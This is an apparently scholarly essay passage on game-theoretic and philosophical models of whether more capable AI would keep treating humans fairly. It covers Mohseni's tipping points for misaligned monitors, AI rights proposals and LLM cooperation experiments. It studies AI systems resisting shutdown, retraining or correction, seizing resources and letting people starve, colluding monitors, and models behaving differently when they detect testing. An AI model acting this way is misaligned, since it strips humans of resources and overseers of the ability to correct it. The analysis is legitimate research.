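*z* = 1 − *x_a*/(σ*q₀*).

With *q₀* at 0.5 and the other figures unchanged, this tipping point is one misaligned variant in six. Below that share, misaligned variants die out, but above it they spread faster as they multiply, because fewer honest monitors remain to catch them. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

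Punishment can also come from outside the AIs' own society, such as from a company that deletes a misaligned model or customers who stop using it. But companies may decide which models to copy for reasons that have little to do with how many resources a model keeps, in which case the result would not apply. It becomes more relevant if AI systems start to acquire resources and copy themselves.

Mohseni finds a further difficulty when AIs care about people to different degrees. An AI that cares a little would rather leave the giving to one that cares more, and the generous AIs then fall behind. If just one AI with its own resources cares less than a single AI would need to, people's share eventually drops to *x_h* or less. A society of AIs could prevent this with penalties, but it would first need a reason to care how its members treated people. The AIs could agree to help only one another,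 as Vanderschraaf's able members could have done.

### Staying alive and being better off

Thompson sounds much more hopeful than Mohseni, partly because he asks an easier question. Thompson asks whether people avoid catastrophe, while Mohseni asks whether they end up better off than they were before AI. Suppose people produced 12 units a period before the AI arrived and still do, but the taxing monopolist now takes 6. They have permanently lost half their output. Thompson can count this as avoiding catastrophe, but the relationship fails Mohseni's standard because he measures from the no-interaction baseline, as Gauthier's proviso would.

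Both can be right about the same AI. If *x_h* is again 0.25 and x̄ is again 0.05, and the AI neither cares about people nor fears them, its interests change as θ rises.

| The AI's independence (θ) | Most it would give people | What its self-interest supports |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.75 | More than 0.25 | It gains by keeping people working, and they may be better off than before AI |
| Between 0.75 and 0.95 | Between 0.05 and 0.25 | It gains by keeping people working, but they are worse off than before AI |
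| Above 0.95 | Less than 0.05 | It does better without their work |

Thompson's rational autocrat fits the first two rows, and the second best. The remaining disagreement is about whether AI will reach the last row. Thompson assumes that human output will stay worth having, while Mohseni assumes that AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable.

### Whether people would still be worth hiring

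Thompson defends his assumption in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI can either mine 50 kilos of zinc or do engineering worth 100, while a person can mine 1 kilo. Each kilo the AI mines takes time in which it could have done engineering worth 2. It therefore gains by paying a person anything less than 2 for a kilo, even though it mines 50 times as fast.

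This shows that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. But it assumes that the person is alive and has what she needs to work. If the land and energy that support her for an hour could power a machine that mines 3 kilos, the AI would get more zinc by taking them. The economics writer Noah Smith, whose version of the argument Mohseni discusses, concedes that if it becomes possible to turn energy into more computing power, starving people to run more AI could be profitable.

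In Mohseni's terms, comparative advantage means only that θ is less than 1. People will be better off than before AI only if what they add is also worth more than the share of resources they need. If they add a tenth of the AI's output and need a quarter of the resources, they have something to sell but can't earn enough to live as they did before.

Competition among AIs would help people get better terms. If two AIs compete to employ people who can work for only one of them, each will raise its offer until it would do equally well without them. People then receive the whole value of their work, which is a share of 1 − θ and so falls from 0.5 to 0.1 as θ rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The AIs might also decline to compete, particularly if they are copies of one model or belong to one company.

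The same limit applies to Thompson's rival AIs. If people's presence is worth nothing to an AI, it has no reason to treat them gently to keep them from leaving. If none of the rivals needs human labour, none has a reason to take in people who flee another, and those people have nowhere to go, like a Chenchu man who had offended every camp.

### An AI that has enough

The discussion so far has assumed that the AI always wants more. If its goal could be fully satisfied, it might be willing to leave people a good deal. An AI whose only aim was to keep one city's water clean would need some pumps, pipes and computing power, but it would have no use for another continent. Mohseni agrees that this matters a great deal. In the runs where the AI's independence, its bargaining power and people's losses from conflict were all high, the typical α required was 0.984 if the value of the goal grew with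 capability, and 0.511 if it didn't.

Economic growth could have a similar effect by reducing the share people need. If κ rises from 10 to 100 and human productivity also rises tenfold, *x_h* falls from 0.25 to 0.025 and the minimum α stays at about 0.80. Mohseni replies that people need land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce these needs only so far. He also points out that needing few resources doesn't give anyone a reason to keep people alive. An AI that has an open-ended goal and doesn't care about people can use even the small share they still need.

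People may want more than resources, too. They may want to be able to correct the AI, and an AI with a limited goal can still object to that, because a correction might stop it achieving the goal. Let *c* be the weight people give to control, ρ the chance that full control would lead them to correct the AI, and *g* the value, at most 1, that it places on what it can achieve. Mohseni shows that an AI with overwhelming bargaining power will leave people better off than before only if α is at least

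ρ*g*/(ρ*g* + *c*).

If *c* is 0.5 and *g* is 1, the level of care required of the AI is 0.5 when ρ is 0.5 and about 0.67 when ρ is 1. The more likely people are to use their control, the more the AI has to care before it will accept that control. This requirement does not rise with the AI's capability, so satiable goals make the problem easier but do not remove it.

An independent AI might leave people alone, as Epicurus thought the gods did. Mohseni accepts that people would then keep what they had before AI, although this would not be cooperation. This outcome requires the AI to get everything it wants without touching anything people use. Even without a war, an AI that bought up land and energy at prices people could not match would leave them with less. As an example of unintended harm, Bengio and colleagues point to the many species that people are driving to extinction.

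Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for instance by polluting. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that greater harm would give them more reason to find a way of paying. The harm would make them willing to pay, but it is unclear what they could offer an AI that needs nothing from them.

Neither Thompson nor Mohseni has measured any of this. Thompson assumes a ranking of the payoffs and works out what follows. Mohseni says he assumes rather than shows that more capable AI will be more independent, bargain harder, fear people less and be able to do them more harm. If new kinds of work for people keep appearing, AI might continue to depend on people indefinitely.

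Some of these quantities could be estimated as AI develops. Mohseni recommends tracking both how capable AI systems are and how much of the labour, chips and electricity they need still depends on people. An AI might pass every test of reasoning while people still ran all the mines, factories and power stations it relied on. Its self-interest would become a concern when it could replace those people.

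## Law, justification and care in place of leverage

An AI that could replace its human workers might still obey a law it shared with people, follow rules that everyone could accept, or care about people for their own sake. None of these would depend on people being able to exclude it.

The economist Robin Hanson made the case for law in 2009, arguing that people should choose their future robots much as they would choose a new country if they had to leave their own. Most would want a place where their skills were in demand and thieves were under control, and few would choose by studying surveys of the inhabitants' values. While robots are about as capable as people, people should want them to be productive and law-abiding. Once robots are far more capable, people would be like retired immigrants, with little work to offer but savings that the law protects. If the robots use the same law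 to keep the peace among themselves, Hanson expects people's small share of a very rich economy to support them comfortably.

Retired people are protected by more than the law. They vote, they have children, and younger workers expect to grow old themselves, which gives those workers a selfish reason to protect pensions. AIs lack that reason because they don't expect to become elderly humans. Hanson's argument therefore relies heavily on AIs and people sharing the same law.

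### Contracts with an AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) focus on the earlier stage, when AIs are strong enough to be dangerous but still have something to gain from people. They propose that such AIs, like corporations, should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage.

Under present law, an AI is its company's property. The company has reason to shut down or retrain an AI with the wrong goals, and the AI has reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein represent this conflict with the following payoffs, with the humans' payoff listed first.

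| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans leave the AI alone | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| Humans attack | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

These payoffs are a thousand times those of the two hunters with their closed bags, and each side does best by attacking. A contract not to fight would not help, because no court would be left to hear the case if one side destroyed the other.

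But courts can enforce smaller bargains. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and either side could sue if the other failed to deliver. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each trade brings each side 3 units. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 units it could have got from a successful surprise attack, so both do better to keep trading.

They leave out impatience and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. This understates the problem, because if a side is impatient enough, no number of trades will do. If δ is the weight a side gives to a benefit one trade ahead, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. If the trades are daily, the AI need only give a benefit a year away about 80 per cent of the weight of one today, but if they are monthly, the figure rises to about 99 per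 cent.

Salib and Goldstein accept that their result also requires trade with no known end. If both sides knew the day human work would lose its value to the AI, each would attack at once, just as hunters cheat from the start if they know which swap will be their last. In practice nobody would know the exact day, but a widespread belief that AIs will soon stop needing human work could still tempt either side to strike first.

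Even when endless trade is worth more than a surprise attack, each side has to trust the other to trade. If trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side does better by trading only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to trade too. If trade is worth 14,000, a 10 per cent chance that the other will trade is enough. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help by showing AIs that people intend to trade.

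They support the general idea with evidence about people. For example, Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less conflict between the two groups. But each group could hurt the other and could not easily do without it.

### The limit Salib and Goldstein set

Salib and Goldstein say that their proposal cannot restrain every AI. If the first AI that people consider for rights can already defeat humans with almost no losses and gains nothing from trading with them, Salib and Goldstein write, humans will die whether or not they grant it rights.

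Salib and Goldstein expect most AIs to fall short of this for a long time, because people might keep a comparative advantage at some kinds of work. That depends on which resource the AI is short of. People do not need computer chips to live, so an AI short of chips could gain by paying people to maintain its servers and saving its own computing power for other things. But people do need energy, so an AI short of energy would do better to seize the power stations and, in their words, "let humans starve in the dark". They add that a more capable AI might end that shortage by building fusion reactors, but it might also find a use for all the new energy.

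Peace can also leave people with very little. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both gain from any peaceful division that gives each more than that. If the AI instead had a 99 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1 per cent, it could expect about 98 per cent from fighting. A peaceful division could still benefit both sides, but people would get at most 2 per cent.

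The rights themselves could bring this situation closer, since an AI that owns property can buy computing power and weapons. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to these rights. An AI might have to disclose how it uses its computing power, and it could not improve its own abilities without human oversight. They would also deny AIs the right to copy themselves freely. Penalties would depend on how much a breach helped the AI escape control, even if nobody had yet come to harm. An AI with property and contracts to lose has more reason to fear a fine than one that expects its owner to delete it anyway.

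### Who enforces the law on the strongest party

A fine deters an AI only if somebody can collect it. Salib and Goldstein argue that law matters because judges, police officers and company managers mostly do what it requires, and each expects the others to do the same. This shared expectation can turn many weak people into a strong group, as Hobbes hoped a sovereign would. But if an AI is stronger than all the people and other AIs who would enforce the law against it, it will obey only if it chooses to.

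Hanson hoped that powerful AIs would enforce the law for their own reasons and that people would benefit too. The removal of the Cherokee is a discouraging case. In 1832 the United States Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that the laws of Georgia had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia went ahead with lotteries that gave Cherokee land to white citizens. In 1838 the army forced most of the remaining Cherokee to move west, and thousands died. The law still worked for the lottery winners, who could buy, sell and defend their new land in court.

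A defender of Hanson could answer that an AI of middling strength would have reason to object if a stronger one robbed people, because it might be next. This is a fair point if nobody can tell where the robberies will stop. But AIs could easily tell people from AIs, as the Georgians could tell the Cherokee from themselves, so they might feel safe with a rule that left only people unprotected.

### An AI that looks for agreement

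People would not need to enforce fair rules on an AI that wanted to follow them. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AIs that act on the agreement everyone affected by a decision would reach under ideal conditions. The proposal applies a theory of human moral judgement, which Levine developed with other psychologists, to machines.

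As in that theory, the AI would take shortcuts when it had no time to consult everyone, by simulating a negotiation or applying an existing rule. Levine and colleagues again score an agreement by multiplying the parties' gains together. In their proposal, the AI should choose the method with the highest expected score after subtracting the time and computing that method uses.

In one of their test cases, an AI must decide whether to open a protected file on a shared drive when it cannot reach the researcher who owns it. Suppose a joint paper is due tonight, and opening the file would gain the owner 3 and her colleague 4. The product of their gains is 12, compared with 0 if the file stays closed. The usual rule forbids opening it, but a simulated negotiation would show that the owner would probably agree. If the simulation uses up 2, it is worth running. If the colleague is merely curious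 about the file, the rule gives the right answer at once.

With this method, the AI decides what the owner would have agreed to. If it is wrong, she can correct it only after it has opened the file. A more powerful AI could make the same mistake about something nobody could later put right.

Levine and colleagues tested their proposal on four language models with 240 cases involving AI agents, half of them easy and half hard. In the hard cases, breaking a familiar rule would benefit everyone concerned. Models told to follow rules gave short answers and did badly on the hard cases. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly always right but wrote the longest answers, and those told to choose a method first came in between. The researchers used their own theory to decide the right answers, so the experiment mainly tests whether models can apply the theory when asked. It does not test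 whether a model would accept an agreement that left it worse off.

An AI's strength does not affect the calculation when it settles a dispute between two people, but it can matter a great deal when the AI is one of the parties, because Levine and colleagues measure gains from what each party would have without cooperation. If that baseline is the no-agreement point, people's share depends on how much the AI could take by force, as the valley band's share did.

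Levine and colleagues say an agreement must be free from coercion, which favours the no-interaction baseline instead. But the AI would have to accept this condition before it started to calculate, as with Gauthier's proviso. Scanlon's test likewise works only on an agent that wants to justify itself to others.

### Whether fairness now would bring fairness later

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, ask what people might owe to AIs. They start from Rawls's account of a person as someone with two moral powers. The first is a sense of justice, which is the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them, and the second is the capacity to form and pursue an idea of what is worth having in life. They argue that neither power requires feelings, so an AI that felt nothing could in principle be a person and make claims of its own.

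They do not think present AIs have these powers, and expect that engineers would have to build them in deliberately. The powers would also have to last. A copy of a language model that runs for a few minutes might conceivably feel something, but it is much less clear that it could be a person. Artificial persons would not simply receive human rights, because they would differ from people in what keeps them in existence and in why they cooperate.

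On this account, being a person does not depend on strength. A far stronger AI with a sense of justice would have to count human beings as persons too, since they have the same two powers, and would owe them fair terms even if they could do nothing for it. This would protect them, but only if the AI has a sense of justice and acts on it. Rawls himself thought that questions of justice arise among people of roughly equal power, and human beings with a sense of justice often act unjustly towards those who are weaker.

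Treating AIs fairly today does not give stronger AIs a self-interested reason to treat people fairly later. An AI that no longer needs people is in the position of Hume's farmer, who gains nothing by helping his neighbour once he has harvested his own corn, even if the neighbour helped him do it. The stronger AI may also be a different system from the one people treated well.

Gratitude could move a far more powerful AI to treat people well, but Trivers explained human gratitude by the benefits of continued exchange, and an AI would need to get it from somewhere else. A sense of justice is more promising. Rawls thought of reasonable people as willing to keep fair terms provided that others do too. An AI that is reasonable in this sense might see past mistreatment as grounds for refusing people fair terms. Treating AIs fairly would remove those grounds, although it could not create the sense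 of justice. It could also make early AIs more willing to trust human promises while people still have something to offer. And if some AIs become persons, people will owe them fair treatment whether or not they return it.

### Hinton's proposal

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed at a conference in Las Vegas that engineers give AIs something like maternal instincts. He said the only example we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one is a mother controlled by her baby. He thought most AIs with such instincts would not want to get rid of them, because they would not want people to die. He admitted he did not know how to build these instincts.

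His reasoning about AIs keeping their instincts is sound but incomplete. A mother who could take a pill to stop loving her child would usually refuse, because she can foresee what would happen to the child. But an AI whose care was slightly wrong would have the same reason to resist correction. If it cared about people being calm, for example, it might oppose any change that would let it tolerate their worrying.

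At the same conference, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with Hinton and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. A baby gets its mother's attention by crying, but she decides what it eats and where it sleeps. She also expects it to grow up, whereas people might remain in the AI's care permanently. Baier's warning that trust can serve oppression applies here too.

Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* gives reasons to doubt that following people's instructions more closely would be the remedy. He imagines humans who serve ants and do what the ants would want, as understood through the ants' own concepts. In one version, the humans find killing anteaters so satisfying that they breed more on farms and release them beside the colonies. In another, the humans may take only actions that ants could recognise. When a fungus spreads, they lead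 infected ants away from the nest but cannot use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. In a third, a council of humans argues about what ants would want if they understood space travel, and sends some ants off at close to the speed of light.

Conitzer finds no completely satisfactory version. A mother avoids some of these difficulties because she relies on her own idea of what is good for her baby, so she can give it medicine that it cannot understand and tries to spit out. If a superintelligent AI cared for people in this way, they would depend on its idea of what was good for them.

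Care can also exist alongside exploitation. Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025), in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, point out that people adore their pets and eat other animals, and that a shepherd protects a flock and sometimes kills part of it. They propose a test of whether an AI can look after weaker agents, control them, use them and justify what it does. In their formal version, the AI must score highly on control, use and self-preservation but only moderately on care. They hope that an AI that passed would avoid treating people like livestock, but an AI could pass the test as defined by treating people that way and explaining why.

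### Care from evolution and care from training

Maternal care evolved because mothers passed on their genes only if their young survived, and neglected young usually died. Even after millions of years of this selection, maternal care is imperfect. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has killed her own young, because it makes the right begging calls. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy has described how human mothers in many societies abandoned infants when they had too little food or help to raise them.

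A language model learns its helpful manner mainly by imitating human writing and then from training that rewards the answers people or other models prefer. This training lacks the check that evolution places on parental care, where offspring die if the care is a pretence, so a model that only seems to care can earn the same reward as one that does. Mohseni's model suggests that a stronger AI with open-ended goals would have to care more about people than a weaker one would to treat them equally well.

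Training has some advantages over evolution. Engineers do not have to wait for AIs to depend on people, and they can try to extend an AI's concern to everyone instead of a few relatives. They can also put an AI in thousands of situations where it seems able to mistreat people without being caught. Its behavior in these situations is good evidence about its motives only if it cannot tell that it is being tested.

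### Cooperation when nobody can punish

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), by Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado, tested how language models behave when selfishness has no consequences for them. Each model played a single round of a public goods game with three other players. Each player had 100 points and could keep them or put them all into a pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. A contributor got back only 50 of its own 100 points, and nobody could punish a player who gave nothing. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed 96 per cent of the time. OpenAI's o1, trained to reason at length before answering, contributed 20 per cent of the time. When Li and Shirado told GPT-4o to reflect on its answer, it contributed less than half as often as before.

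GPT-4o was evidently generous without needing a threat. It may have been giving agreeable answers out of habit, which would explain why reflection made it so much less generous. This is worrying for anyone who hopes AIs will stay kind as they get better at calculating their advantage. But the same company made both models, and different training might produce a reasoning model that gives more.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments like Axelrod's and found that models from different companies differed sharply in how much they cooperated. They varied the chance that a match would end after each move. In the harshest version that chance was 75 per cent, leaving a one in four chance of another move. The threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another move is at least one half,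 so a purely selfish player had no reason to cooperate. Google's Gemini almost stopped cooperating. OpenAI's model still cooperated on more than nine moves in ten and did badly because other players exploited it.

The results describe the tendencies of particular models, most of which their makers have already replaced. We cannot infer from these results how a far stronger AI would behave. The models were playing for points, and none could have taken the other players' points by force.
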